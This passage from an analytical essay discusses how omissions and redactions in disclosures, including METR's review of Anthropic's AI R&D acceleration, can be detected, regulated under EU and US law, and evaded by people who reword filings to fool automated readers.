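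Probably none of the methods tested so far would have caught this from the public text. The sentence answers the question, contains no suspicious wording and agrees with the company's central estimate. A careful reader could at most have asked how close to two the figure was. METR's access to the private version exposed the gap. A model given both versions could easily have caught it by listing the private report's facts and marking the remark about exceeding two as absent from the public one.

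Brinsa reports that between 12 August and 29 October 2026 METR saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers, but did not ask to test the unreleased models and was not given them. METR's resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

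This "twice" is consistent with the August report, which compared research with and without AI assistance. METR instead compared the pace of improvement in two periods, and attributed most but not all of the increase to AI. METR was also uncertain about the figure. Brinsa notes that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team, and that its estimate from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. The summary above Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits the qualifiers "likely" and "on well-specified tasks" when it says that the company is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

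Readers can't check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about them, White (2026) replied for the company in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that the material was commercially sensitive and that the company would not give the committee the full version. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify, called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess, and said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

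The company's stated reasons for redacting are plausible, and they weaken any inference from what it left out. Disclosure might help competitors, so the company would have a motive to redact even if the evidence were entirely reassuring. A company with something to hide could give the same reasons, and an outsider couldn't tell the two apart.

The redactions were at least visible, because METR had the right to disclose that the company had made them and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is close to Grice's example of a speaker who openly opts out. Even so, Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

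The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly distinguished redactions from silent omissions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and he urged Congress to subpoena the full version. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he found the August report fairly encouraging "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Silent omissions are harder to question because, unlike redactions, they don't show readers that something is missing.

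The terms of a review also affect what a reader can conclude from it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of another part of the August report. The company could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Without that statement, a reader would not know whether a mild passage reflected the evidence or the possibility of a veto.

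An expert can find some gaps without any secret data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that the argument in the company's previous report, from February 2026, left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A model could in principle also look for missing steps in reasoning like this one. Such help would be welcome, since Mowshowitz mentions that keeping up with these reports means reading 186 pages every so often.

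### What the law allows and requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes several of these uses as high-risk. The list covers systems that law enforcement, migration and border authorities use as polygraphs or similar tools. It also covers systems that law enforcement bodies use to evaluate the reliability of evidence when investigating or prosecuting crimes, systems that help migration and border authorities assess evidence in asylum and visa applications, and systems that help judges research and interpret facts.

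High-risk systems are legal, but their developers have to document them, manage their risks and make sure a person can oversee them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

Much of the screening that companies and regulators might do falls outside these categories. The categories concern public authorities, so a company that screens its suppliers' safety reports is not running a "polygraph" in the Act's sense. Under the Act's preamble, systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as law enforcement systems either. The Act also exempts systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, unless they profile individuals. A developer might claim this exemption for a model that summarises testimony, even though a summary that drops "to my knowledge" can change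 what a witness appears to have said.

A related ban, in force since February 2025, prohibits employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It applies only to systems that use biometric data such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover software that reads only a transcript.

The Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. In Loconte and colleagues' experiment, people relied too little on an accurate system, so a warning against trusting it would have made their verdicts worse. Overseers would gain more from knowing the base rate and the share of past flags that proved correct.

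American securities law limits how investors can use a flagged omission. Under *Macquarie v. Moab*, investors who sue under the anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), must identify a statement that the missing fact makes misleading. If a tool reports only that a company left out the failure of valve 4, that finding alone does not support a claim. The investors would also need a statement such as "All twelve valves completed their March tests", and an argument that a reasonable reader would take it to mean that all twelve passed. They would then have to show that the company meant to deceive or was reckless, and no detector supplies evidence of that.

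The Securities and Exchange Commission can act on an omission alone when the law requires a company to disclose the missing item, as American rules do for known trends likely to affect its business. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can also sue if the registration document leaves out a required fact. A checklist of required disclosures would therefore suit regulators and these investors better than a general search for anything missing. It would also produce fewer false alarms, because a company does not have to answer for leaving out information it was not required to disclose.

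### Writing for the machine

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, studied American company filings and found that firms whose filings attracted more automated downloads made those filings easier for software to process. In 2011, researchers had published a list of words that signal bad news in financial writing, and investors' programs began to count them. Firms with many machine readers then used fewer of the listed words, and their executives came to sound more positive to software that analyses voices on earnings calls.

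To do this, the firms only needed to describe their bad news in different words. A language model is harder to fool than a word list because it can recognise euphemisms, but it is also easier to rehearse against. Ma and colleagues have made Eva-4B public, and it is small enough to run cheaply. An executive's staff could put draft answers through it before a call and rewrite them until it labelled them "direct".

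Executives assessed by such a model would learn to stop hedging. Eva-4B tends to mark down "We do expect it to occur soon", so "It will occur soon" is the safer answer even when the executive is unsure. If an overseer penalizes honest uncertainty, careful speakers will either be flagged or learn to overclaim, and the transcripts will look more candid but contain less information.

Checks against a record are harder to evade by rewording, because a report that omits the two failed valves omits them however it is phrased. The manager would have to mention the failures somewhere, even if only in an appendix, or keep them out of the record. A regulator can make it difficult to keep them out by having the testing contractor send her its log directly. Keeping a detector's details secret would also make it harder to rehearse against it, but people it wrongly flagged could not find out why or challenge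 the result.
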